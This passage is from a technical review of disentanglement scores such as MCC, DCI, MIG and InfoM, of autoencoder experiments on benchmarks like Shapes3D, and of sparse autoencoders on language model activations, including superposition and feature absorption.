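(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues proved that for any ε between 0 and 1, MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. If both units hold s + p, the code cannot separate the factors at all, but MCC is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 at ρ = 0.9.

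The near-zero DCI scores that Joshi and colleagues criticize may be correct. They describe the codes as only moderately mixed, but they measure mixing by the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, and a rotation has a condition number of 1 however thoroughly it mixes the factors. Their matrices combined random rotations with some stretching, so typically every unit depended on all ten factors, and a modularity score should be near zero.

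R² did not change as the factors became more correlated, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But it can't replace a modularity score, because it is 1 for both the separated code and every invertible linear mixture of it. MIG and T-MEX do distinguish these codes. For perfect copies of the factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99, while T-MEX, a newer score that tests for conditional independence, stayed near 1. This supports conditioning as the remedy.

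Correlation between factors can change both the code and its score, so small differences in score are hard to interpret. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trained models on Shapes3D with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. DCI disentanglement was about 0.80 in each case, compared with 0.84 without correlation. This drop is within the spread of the three training runs, and even a larger drop would not show whether the models mixed the factors more.

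### Factors missing from the labels or the code

Every score so far assumes that the list of factors is complete. Suppose the disc also varies in brightness, but nobody recorded it. A unit that encodes both size and brightness carries information about only one labelled factor, so MIR counts it as pure. A unit that encodes only brightness has a row of zeros, apart from estimation errors, which MIR may turn into an arbitrary score.

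Predicting each unit from the labelled factors, instead of the factors from the units, is one way to check for unlabelled factors. If the pictures and the encoder contain no noise, a complete list of factors determines every unit. So if a flexible predictor explains only part of a unit's variance, an unlabelled factor is a likely reason.

The list of factors can also include redundant ones. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit in which sensors measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that holds temperature and current loses no information, but it represents only two of the four labels. In their tests, R² and DCI accounted for a missing factor's redundancy when it was a function of one other factor, but no score did when it was a function of two.

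MCC averages only over the matched pairs, so it does not detect a factor that is missing from the code. With ten independent factors and a single unit that copied one of them, MCC was 1, while R² was about 0.1. DCI disentanglement can have the same flaw. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe two units whose importances for two factors are (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.09). The second factor hardly appears in the code, but the score is 0.957 because the second unit has little weight.

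Joshi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited samples, DCI's disentanglement and completeness both reach 1 for a perfect code of any subset of independent factors. In their experiment with 1,000 samples, however, disentanglement fell steadily as they removed factors. The proof assumes that a predictor assigns no importance to any unit when the predictor cannot predict its factor. Decision-tree software often rescales importances to sum to 1 regardless of accuracy, which may explain the difference.

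Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed a score, 3CharM, that does penalize missing factors. For each unit, it computes the mutual information with every factor and subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. Each factor then receives the largest difference among the units that are more informative about it than about any other factor, or 0 if there are no such units. The score is the sum of these differences over the factors, divided by the factors' total entropy. A code with 1.8 bits about each of the disc's two factors in separate units gets 3.6/4 = 0.90, and removing the unit for position halves this. But one good unit per factor is enough for a high score, so adding any number of mixed units to this code leaves the score at 0.90.

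A simpler fix is to report explicitness for every factor. These scores can still mislead when factors are correlated, because a predictor can recover a factor the code does not contain from one it does. If s and p have a correlation of 0.9 and the code contains only s, a linear regression still predicts p with an R² of 0.81, and the average over both factors is 0.91. Joshi and colleagues observed this inflation in their tests. If the dataset allows it, computing the score on samples in which the factors vary independently removes the problem.

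### More units than factors

MCC pairs each factor with one unit, so it is unsuitable for codes that spread a factor over several units. Joshi and colleagues tested codes in which each factor had its own group of units. Groups of two held the factor's sine and cosine, while in larger groups each unit covered one interval of the factor's range. No unit mixed factors, so DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to 0.65 with ten.

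For linear mixtures, adding units misleadingly raised DCI disentanglement, from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten. This is probably because some of the 50 random mixtures of five factors happen to consist mostly of one factor. The predictors can rely on those units, and the others then get little weight in the score. A wide autoencoder could therefore score high on DCI disentanglement because of its width alone.

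Only extra units that were rescaled copies of a single factor left MCC, DCI and R² all unchanged. Joshi and colleagues recommend evaluating wide codes with several scores and comparing these codes with ones that have as many units as factors. Another useful control is a random linear mixture with as many units as the trained code, since it shows how high the score can go without any separation.

### Too few samples

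Even random noise correlates slightly with the factors in a finite sample. With n samples, these chance correlations have a typical size of 1/√n. MCC picks the largest ones, so with m units it reaches at least roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

Joshi and colleagues found that pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples and as many factors as units. The formula gives only 0.48 for that case, and they attribute the difference to the formula's inaccuracy in small samples.

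They advise against trusting MCC when the number of units exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, but their formula doesn't support a fixed cutoff. It gives 0.21 for 10 units and 100 samples, but 0.05 for 4,096 units and 8,192 samples, where the ratio is five times as high. Their other recommendation, to compute each score on a random code of the same size, is safer.

InfoE can also be too high for noise, because Hsu and colleagues evaluate the regression on the same samples they used to fit it. For a continuous factor, a regression on m units of pure noise explains on average m/(n − 1) of the variance in n samples. With the 10,000 samples that Hsu and colleagues used, this is 0.002 for 20 units but 0.41 for 4,096 units. Evaluating the regression on held-out samples removes this bias. Joshi and colleagues computed R² that way, and it stayed near zero for noise.

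With five factors, MCC settled by about 100 samples in most of the tests. DCI, MIG, InfoM and T-MEX needed roughly 500 or more, as did R² when the code was curved. At 50 samples, InfoM and MIG returned no value. MCC settles on the wrong value for mixtures of strongly correlated factors, so its early stability is not an advantage there.

### The choice of predictor

DCI can change with the predictor even if the code stays the same. Take two factors, z and z³, and a code that copies each into its own unit. A linear regression for z³ uses only the second unit, which predicts it perfectly, so disentanglement is 1. Decision trees can predict either factor from either unit. They may divide the importance between the two, which lowers the score. Joshi and colleagues observed this drop and describe it as confusing a factor's predictability with disentanglement. (They explain the linear case by saying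 that z and z³ are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. In fact their correlation is 0.77, but the regression ignores the first unit anyway, because the second leaves nothing to explain.)

Hsu and colleagues object that DCI with decision trees is very sensitive to settings such as tree depth, which some earlier studies never tuned. Both the computation required and the sensitivity grow with the number of units. In their own results on Shapes3D, an autoencoder with quantised vectors scored higher than a β-VAE on InfoM (0.72 to 0.59) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.40 to 0.61).

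InfoM avoids the choice of predictor because it trains none, but it depends on the mutual information estimator instead. Measuring explicitness requires choosing a predictor, because the property concerns how simple a predictor can be. InfoE uses linear predictors. DCI-ES, a 2023 extension of DCI by Eastwood and colleagues, instead measures how accuracy improves as the predictor becomes more powerful, and adds a score for the size of the code. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which tests interpretability methods on known concepts, reports all the DCI-ES scores except size.

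### Curved codes

A unit can determine a factor exactly without being proportional to it. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of two factors, uniform between −1 and 1, and two units that hold their fifteenth powers. The code is modular and compact, but SAP is only 0.32. This is the R² between z and z¹⁵:

(1/17)² / (1/3 · 1/31) = 0.32.

InfoE gives the same number, which is correct for InfoE because a linear predictor recovers little of the factor. SAP is misleading here because it uses a measure of explicitness to judge compactness.

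SAP can also miss a unit that mixes factors nonlinearly. Sepliarskaia and colleagues add a third unit, z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵, to two units that copy the factors. The third unit depends on both factors, but a linear fit on it predicts neither well. They report a SAP of 0.98. The formula gives 0.90, which is still far too high for a score that should penalise the extra unit.

When a curve only rises or only falls, the usual fix is to replace values with their ranks. In the fifteenth-power example, ordinary MCC is 0.57, and MCC with rank correlations is 1. Ranks also help when estimating mutual information with bins. With 20 bins of equal width, 86% of the values of z¹⁵ fall into the two middle bins, so the estimate misses much of the unit's information. Ranks spread the values evenly over the bins.

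Ranks do not help when the code represents an angle θ by sin θ and cos θ. The two units determine θ completely, but if θ is uniform over the full turn, a linear regression of θ on them has an R² of only 0.61, because θ jumps from 360° to 0°. Changing the label from θ to sin θ and cos θ raises the R² to 1.

### Scores without true factors

The underlying factors of most real datasets are unknown. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes a Latent Space Separation Index for such data. It measures whether different units are associated with different input variables, such as pixels or table columns.

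The index starts from a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each input variable. Lang and colleagues fill it either by varying one unit at a time and recording how much each reconstructed variable changes, or by fitting a sparse linear regression of the units on the input variables. For each pair of units, they add up the absolute differences between the two rows and divide by the sum of all entries in both rows. This ratio is 1 if the units share no variables and 0 if their rows are identical. The index is a weighted average of the ratio over all pairs, multiplied by two corrections that lower it if the code leaves out many variables or concentrates on a few units.

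A high value shows that the units affect separate parts of the data, but those parts need not correspond to the factors. Suppose the true factors of a picture are its overall brightness and the difference in brightness between its left and right halves. A code with one unit for each half mixes both factors equally in each unit, yet its index is 1. The correct code has an index of 0 because both units affect every pixel equally. The disc's size and position also change many of the same pixels, so a perfect code for them would score below 1.

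Lang and colleagues call the index a "non-causal proxy" for disentanglement. They report that it rises consistently with two label-based scores on synthetic tables, but their results support this only partly. On the larger table, with six factors, the β-VAE was clearly the worst of six models by every measure. On the smaller table, with four factors, the β-VAE had the lowest index, 0.37, but another model with an index of 0.63 did slightly worse on both label-based scores. The two ways of filling the matrix can also disagree. For the same β-VAE on the smaller table, the regression gave 0.91 rather than 0.37.

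The index was much lower on real data. For their own model and the version that varies the units, it was 0.08 for gene expression, 0.12 for photographs of faces and 0.18 for handwritten digits. Lang and colleagues point out that one gene can take part in several biological processes. A low index may therefore reflect overlap between the true factors rather than a mixed code.

Decoder orthogonality, another label-free score, is the average absolute cosine between the decoder columns of different units. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, computed it for sparse autoencoders trained on sentence embeddings, each a list of 1,024 numbers representing a sentence's meaning. They found values of 0.037 to 0.041, which they take as evidence that the units represent distinct concepts.

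But random directions in 1,024 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(1,024π)) = 0.025, so an untrained decoder would score better. The average also hides redundancy, since giving every unit in a 12,288-unit decoder an exact duplicate would raise it by less than 0.0001. The score cannot detect rotation either, because if the patterns for s and p are orthogonal and equally long, those for s + p and s − p are orthogonal too. One unit that Shin and Kim list responds to "Ajax" as a football club, a warship and a hero of the Trojan War.

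Both scores can reveal some poor codes, such as one in which all units affect the same variables or all columns point the same way. They can also help compare training runs on the same data, but neither can show that the units match the factors.

### Which scores to report

Hsu and colleagues rank modularity first, explicitness second and compactness a distant third. That order suits codes in which several units may encode the same factor. The three scores should be reported separately, because an average would hide which property is lacking. MIR or InfoM can measure modularity when the factors are independent. When they are correlated, CInfoM is preferable if they are discrete and the sample is large enough. Explicitness should be reported for every factor alongside modularity, because a code can score perfectly on modularity while omitting most factors. It should be measured on samples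 that were not used to train the predictor.

MCC is most useful when the code has as many units as there are factors and the factors are close to independent. DCI adds a check that doesn't rely on mutual information, but readers need to know which predictor was used and how it was tuned. Papers that report either score should also give the number of active units, the rule for excluding inactive ones and the sample size.

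Two baselines help interpret these scores. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code of the same size, which shows what value each score gives for noise. The second baseline is a random rotation of the trained code. Rotation keeps all the linearly readable information but mixes the units, so R² should stay the same and modularity should fall. If modularity hardly changes, it provides no evidence that training aligned the units with the factors.

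## Experiments where the true factors are known

### Autoencoders on six generated factors

The proofs don't show what a trained network does when its reconstruction is imperfect, its decoder is nonlinear, or its code is not forced to be affine. Whittington and colleagues first tested their constraints on synthetic data. Each dataset has 200,000 samples, and each sample has six independent factors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix maps these factors to 50 measurements in the linear dataset, and a random network with one hidden layer of 28 ReLUs maps them to 50 measurements in the nonlinear dataset. They trained every model from five random seeds and drew a new matrix or network each time.

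Both of their autoencoders have ten latent units. The linear one has no hidden layers. The deep one has an encoder with hidden layers of 500, 300 and 100 units, and a decoder with the same layers in reverse. The loss adds three penalties to the reconstruction error:

- 0.5 times the total amount by which latent units fall below zero
- 0.005 times the sum of squared latent activities
- 0.001 times the sum of squared weights in all layers

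In both the linear and the deep autoencoder, the codes reached a high MIR only with all three penalties. The paper plots MIR during training but gives no numerical values. The units in supervised networks with one hidden layer were also unmixed only with all three penalties. Low activity and low weights were both necessary in the ablation, although the paper's text sometimes describes either one as sufficient.

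The theory predicts all three failures. Removing either the nonnegativity penalty or the activity penalty lets the network mix factors without increasing the loss. Removing the weight penalty makes the activity penalty ineffective, because the network can shrink its activities and enlarge its weights to compensate.

The linear experiment nearly matches the setting of Theorem 2, except that the output passes through a sigmoid. The deep experiment is more informative because the theorem covers neither its encoder nor its decoder. But giving each of the six factors a rectified pair would take twelve units, and the network had only ten, so it had less opportunity to avoid biases than a wide autoencoder would.

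In a supervised experiment, Whittington and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of ReLUs. When the inputs were linear mixtures of the factors, every layer separated the factors. When they cubed each input, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. The last hidden layer connects linearly to the target, so the theory applies there directly. The early layers probably mix the factors because they have to undo the cubing first, and cannot be linear in the factors while they do so.

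Whittington and colleagues give one set of penalty strengths for both autoencoders and do not explain how they chose it. It is unclear whether they used the true factors to tune the penalties, or how much the result depends on these values.

### Variational autoencoders on images

For images, they switched to variational autoencoders to compare their results with the literature. A variational autoencoder adds a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term to the reconstruction error. This term measures how far the distribution the encoder assigns to each unit is from a standard Gaussian. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1, which limits how much information the code can carry.

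The KL term already includes an activity penalty. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

as Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, write it out. Averaged over the data, the first part is half the activity energy of the means. Whittington and colleagues therefore added no activity penalty of their own. They used a ReLU to keep the means nonnegative and penalised the squared weights of the decoder's dense layers.

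The earlier argument about biases shows why the ReLU could help. For two independent uniform factors with variance 1, the first part of the KL term is 0.5 per unit at every rotation if the means can be negative. In a nonnegative affine code, it is 2 per unit when each unit encodes one factor and 3.5 after a 45-degree rotation, so the KL term favours alignment with the factors.

Whittington and colleagues trained these models on Shapes3D, which has six factors, and dSprites, which has five. Each model had ten latent units and β equal to 1. They varied the strength of the weight penalty from 0.01 to 1 and trained five seeds per setting. MIG rose with the weight penalty on both datasets and was generally higher than for any β-VAE they trained. Adding a ReLU to a β-VAE also raised its MIG. This comparison is the most direct evidence in their image experiments that nonnegativity helps disentanglement,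 because the two models differ only in the ReLU.

They also plotted MIG against R², their measure of reconstruction accuracy. Their models had a high MIG and reconstructed well, but the β-VAEs with a high MIG on dSprites reconstructed poorly because they had stopped using some of their units. MIG alone would not show this poor reconstruction. Their own high-scoring dSprites model had also stopped using one unit.

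Since MIG measures compactness, these results do not directly test the theorems, which guarantee modularity but allow copies. The KL term in a variational autoencoder favors compactness by penalizing copies, which an L2 activity penalty in a plain autoencoder does not do. Replacing a unit with two copies, each with half the squared signal and the same noise variance, preserves the information and the total energy. But the part of the KL term that depends on σ is counted twice, which adds 1.8 when σ = 0.1.

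Rolínek and colleagues showed that the independent noise also favours some rotations over others, so nonnegativity is not the only influence on the axes. Whittington and colleagues report results for the whole range of weight penalties, which avoids relying on one favourable choice. But picking the best strength from their MIG curves uses the true factors.

### Random seeds and the choice of settings

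They judged their scores against the large 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, in which random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the method. The methods in that study enforced the properties their losses encouraged, such as independence between units. But Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels, and no sign that better disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

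Their longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics do not always agree on which codes are disentangled. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also illustrates the effect of random seeds. It describes the variability of its disentanglement score as very large, even with 100 separately trained networks.

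When a penalty's strength has to be tuned, a search over strengths and seeds will usually turn up some model with a high disentanglement score, but a user without labels for the true factors cannot tell which model it is. To compare methods fairly, researchers have to give each one a similar search and then retrain the chosen setting with new seeds.

### Latent quantisation and a common test

Hsu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, using InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. They trained the models on Shapes3D and three harder datasets: MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D, which shows a simulated robot arm. Every model had twice as many latent units as the dataset had factors. The comparison included BioAE, an autoencoder with the constraints of Whittington and colleagues.

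Their own method, latent quantisation, replaces the encoder's output for each unit with the nearest of ten values learned during training. Suppose the disc has ten sizes and ten positions, each numbered from 0 to 9. Two units can store all 100 combinations if one follows size and the other position. A unit that held the sum of size and position would need 19 values, so some different sums would have to share a value.

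Quantisation alone does not prevent mixing, since two units could store the 100 combinations in a scrambled order. Hsu and colleagues therefore add unusually strong weight decay, because they conjecture that the simplest mapping from an organised code to the pictures is close to the true one. Without the weight decay, average modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

The table shows InfoM for each dataset, followed by the averages of all three scores. The β-TCVAE is a β-VAE variant that penalises only the statistical dependence between units. The last two methods are described below.

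| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average InfoM | Average InfoE | Average InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Quantised vectors with weight decay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
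| Latent quantisation | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Tripod | – | – | – | – | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Plain autoencoder, then ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

BioAE was more modular than the plain autoencoder on all four datasets. It also scored higher on DCI disentanglement, which does not use mutual information, averaging 0.29 against the plain autoencoder's 0.12. These results are the best published evidence that nonnegativity and low activity energy help a plain autoencoder on images. However, BioAE was less explicit on average, and when Hsu and colleagues varied one of its units on Isaac3D, the decoder often produced poor pictures.

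Twice as many units as factors is exactly enough for one rectified pair per factor. The L2 activity penalty is the same for separated and mixed pairs, so the theory does not guarantee separation. That might explain the modest scores, but Hsu and colleagues did not check whether BioAE had learned such pairs.

BioAE also had a lower average modularity than the β-VAE, whereas Whittington and colleagues had reported that their models scored higher than β-VAEs. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different networks, objectives and metrics. Whittington and colleagues added their constraints to a variational autoencoder and measured MIG. BioAE has no KL term, and its modularity was measured with InfoM.

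For each method and dataset, Hsu and colleagues tuned one regularisation strength. The values listed in their appendix are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for BioAE's activity penalty, and five values of β between 0.1 and 10 for the β-VAE. They picked the best-performing setting over two seeds and retrained it with five new ones, considering only autoencoders with near-perfect reconstruction. The new seeds guard against lucky runs, but they chose the setting using the true factors, so the scores show what each method can achieve when tuned with labels.

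Of the methods Hsu and colleagues compared, latent quantisation has the highest modularity on every dataset except Falcor3D, where the β-VAE tied with it and quantised vectors with weight decay did better. Some of its advantage may come from the benchmarks, whose factors take a limited number of values, just as the quantised units do. Hsu and colleagues raise this concern and say they do not understand why the method works so well. The estimators also differ, counting values for quantised units but using nearest neighbours for continuous ones. DCI again supports the main result, averaging 0.59 for latent quantisation and 0.37 for the β-VAE.

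*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024), a successor, adds two penalties to quantisation. One penalises statistical dependence between units, and the other penalises interactions in which one unit changes another's effect on the picture, measured by the decoder's mixed second derivatives.

An earlier form of the second penalty had the scale loophole: doubling all the latent activities and adjusting the decoder to compensate cuts the second derivatives to a quarter, and their squares to a sixteenth, without changing any picture. Tripod closes the loophole by multiplying each derivative by the standard deviations of the two units involved and dividing the mixed terms by the total. Combining the older versions of the three components worked poorly, and removing any one component from Tripod lowered its scores. Tripod's average modularity is only 0.02 higher than that of latent quantisation,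 but its explicitness and compactness improved more. The strengths of both added penalties need tuning.

Baykal and colleagues also combine quantisation with a penalty on dependence, but let all units share one set of allowed values. Hsu and colleagues had found that sharing lowered average modularity from 0.76 to 0.68. Baykal and colleagues still report results close to or better than those of earlier methods on three datasets, so the dependence penalty may compensate for the sharing.

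### Rotating the code after training

All these methods search for the right axes during training. Nelson and colleagues instead trained plain autoencoders with weight decay, then rotated the codes with linear ICA. They followed the protocol of Hsu and colleagues, including selecting models with the true factors, but trained three seeds per setting.

The rotation raised InfoM from 0.36 to 0.78 on Shapes3D, from 0.37 to 0.68 on Falcor3D and from 0.41 to 0.64 on Isaac3D, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D. These figures and those in the table above come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly higher averages of 0.65, 0.83 and 0.40 for the three scores.

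Nelson and colleagues conclude that this simple recipe outperforms specialised models on average. It does outperform the continuous models in their main table, but it leads the β-VAE by only 0.05 in average InfoM, and the standard error of that average is about 0.06 with three seeds. The main table also omits the quantised models. In the appendix, latent quantisation and quantised vectors with weight decay are both more modular than the recipe on all four datasets. A better description of the result is that the recipe matches the best continuous models and is much simpler.

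Explicitness was the same before and after the rotation on every dataset, because a linear predictor can undo any rotation. (The main table shows a rise from 0.40 to 0.66 on MPI3D, which no rotation can produce. The appendix gives 0.66 for both.) On Shapes3D, a linear predictor could recover the factors almost perfectly from the plain autoencoder's code, even though the code's InfoM was only 0.36. Most of what remained after training was to find the right rotation.

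This divides disentanglement into two tasks, learning a code in which the factors are nearly linear and then finding their axes. ICA finds the axes without affecting the reconstruction, because the decoder can undo the rotation. An activity penalty trades off against reconstruction error throughout training, and Dorrell and colleagues found that too strong a penalty can itself cause mixing. A penalty intended to align the axes should therefore be compared with the same autoencoder followed by ICA. On these benchmarks, BioAE's average modularity was 0.54, against 0.64 for the autoencoder with ICA.

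The first task is harder to guarantee. The theory of Nelson and colleagues assumes that the generating process approximately preserves distances, and they test this assumption on images of a white square that can move sideways and grow. Moving the square brightens one edge and darkens the opposite one, while growing brightens both, so the two changes are orthogonal. Distances are not preserved exactly, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, distances stretch by up to a factor of two. The distortion can be much greater in real pictures, and ICA cannot straighten a curved code.

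The benchmarks also suit ICA unusually well. Shapes3D and the other three datasets each have exactly one picture for every combination of factor values. The factors are therefore independent, and their even spread makes them clearly non-Gaussian. ICA relies on both properties.

Correlated factors would violate ICA's main assumption, which is that the factors are independent. A nonnegative affine code with low energy could still separate correlated factors if their extreme values occurred in every combination. These experiments therefore do not show which approach is better on correlated data.

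### Sparse latents on images

Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Nelson and colleagues included a model with an L1 penalty on its latent units, so their comparisons don't show how such a penalty affects modularity on images. BioAE's activity penalty is L2. Rhodes and Lee, in the test described earlier, applied an L1 penalty to the decoder's Jacobian instead of the activities.

The calculations for linear decoders suggest that, for evenly spread factors like those in these benchmarks, L1 should favour separating the factors in a nonnegative affine code but mixing them in a signed code or one with rectified pairs. A plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty could fall into either case, depending partly on how many units it has. Training one at several widths and reporting InfoM would distinguish the two predictions, although a nonlinear decoder might behave differently from both.

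Several papers encourage sparse latents through the prior of a variational autoencoder, the distribution that the KL term pulls the code towards. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* replaces the usual Gaussian with a mixture. In its sparsest version, 80% of a unit's values come from a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the rest come from a standard Gaussian. The codes became sparser, but much less so without an extra penalty that pulled the overall distribution of codes towards the prior.

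Varying single units of these models changed the pictures consistently, which the paper takes as evidence that the units capture meaningful features. But a unit that mixes two factors can also change a picture consistently, for example by making an object larger and darker at the same time. Only a comparison with the true factors could rule out such mixing, and for the sparse prior the paper relies instead on a sparsity score and inspection of the pictures.

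Other models use a spike-and-slab prior, under which a unit is either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous distribution. *Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model* (2022) shows that this prior forces units that carry no important information towards zero. This explains how the model removes superfluous units, but not why each remaining unit should follow a single factor. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) states that sparse variational autoencoders typically learn more disentangled codes, but it cites earlier work for this claim.

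Clapham and colleagues (2026) studied β-VAEs, two other regularised models and autoencoders with L2 regularisation, but no L1 model. They classified units as active or inactive by the entropy of their mean activity. When they normalised the codes, units that had appeared inactive still slightly improved predictions in later tasks. They conclude that inactivity often reflects a unit's scale rather than a complete loss of information. A future test of L1 on images would have to account for this, because the penalty shrinks activities and a fixed threshold could exclude weak but informative units from the score.

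## Sparse autoencoders on language model activations

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that it updates from layer to layer. These activations are hard to interpret because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, Bricken et al. and Huben et al. trained autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the activations of small language models. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), some latent units responded to recognisable subjects, such as DNA sequences or legal terms. Other groups soon trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers in this field usually call the factors "features".

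### More features than dimensions

The usual justification for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains, this hypothesis assumes that features are directions in activation space and that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once.

The smallest example has two nonnegative features, s and p, and one dimension, which holds x = s − p. When only one feature is active, max(x, 0) returns s and max(−x, 0) returns p. If each is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active in one input in 10,000. When both are active with equal values, x is zero and neither can be recovered.

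With more dimensions, a network can use directions that are almost orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768 = 0.036. If a feature is active at strength 1 along with 40 others, reading it off along its own direction picks up interference of about √40 × 0.036 = 0.23, which leaves the feature recognisable. With 4,000 others, the interference would be about 2.3, too large for the feature to be recognisable.

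In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small autoencoder with sparse inputs. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of such networks. The bounds are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

### The loss, and how much of the theory applies

Under this hypothesis, an activation vector x is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that is never negative and usually zero. An SAE tries to recover the directions and the coefficients:

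z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The second term of the objective is the L1 penalty. The objective closely resembles Hoyer's nonnegative sparse coding, but the patterns (the decoder's columns) may have negative entries, and a trained encoder computes the activities in one step. The columns usually have length 1, so the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and enlarging the columns to compensate. The code is typically 16 to 64 times as wide as the input. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 units for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2,304 dimensions per layer.

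If the hypothesis is right, the features are nonnegative and rarely active, which is the case in which L1 favours separate units. Other assumptions of the earlier theory fail:

- There are more features than dimensions, so their patterns cannot be linearly independent and no affine code can recover them all. Recovery has to rely on sparsity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparse coding can recover individual features from mixed activations if, roughly, no small set of patterns is linearly dependent. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that a wider code only supplies more candidate directions, and doesn't establish that the network uses them.
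- Nobody has a list of the true features, so MIR and similar scores are unavailable.
- Reconstruction is imperfect. In 2024, Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a model predict text as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

Features in language are also far from independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Problems arise even when one feature implies the other but not the reverse.

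### Feature absorption and feature splitting

Let s be the feature "starts with S" and p the feature "is the word *short*". Whenever p is active, so is s. Suppose both features have strength 1, their patterns d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal, and s is active in 25% of tokens and p in 5%.

A separated code uses one unit for each feature, so both units are active on "short". The unit for p can instead have (d₁ + d₂)/√2 as its decoder column. It then reconstructs "short" by itself with an activity of √2, and the unit for s stays off.

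| Code | Activities on "short" | L1 on "short" | Average L1, all tokens | Average active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Both codes reconstruct every token exactly, so the absorbed code has the lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller. Its general unit represents "starts with S, except *short*". That unit depends on both features, so the code is no longer modular. Anyone who uses the unit to find words that start with S will miss some of them without knowing it.

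L1 favoured a joint unit for two bars for the same reason, but that required an extra unit. Absorption doesn't, because "short" never occurs without its first letter, so the unit for "short" can always represent both. Making the features rarer therefore doesn't remove the incentive for absorption.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, proved that L1 favours absorption to any degree. If the specific unit takes over a share α of the general feature, the L1 penalty on "short" is

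(1 − α) + √(1 + α²),

which falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at one half and 1.41 at full absorption.

Feature splitting is a related problem. A wide SAE may have units for algebra, geometry and other branches of mathematics, but none for mathematics as a whole. If every mathematical text belongs to exactly one branch, the specific units can absorb the general feature until the general unit is never active. The remaining units may each have a clear meaning, so splitting mainly reduces compactness, whereas absorption reduces modularity. Jin and colleagues object that splitting hides the general concept that the model may use, and fills the code with variations on known concepts.

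### TopK and JumpReLU

L1's shrinkage also harms reconstruction, and Shin and Kim give this as their reason for using the top-k rule (TopK). JumpReLU instead gives each unit a learned threshold, sets activities below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty turned activities of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.8, 0.1 and 0. TopK with k = 2, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2, would turn them into 1, 0.3 and 0. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit on active units to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active units than others.

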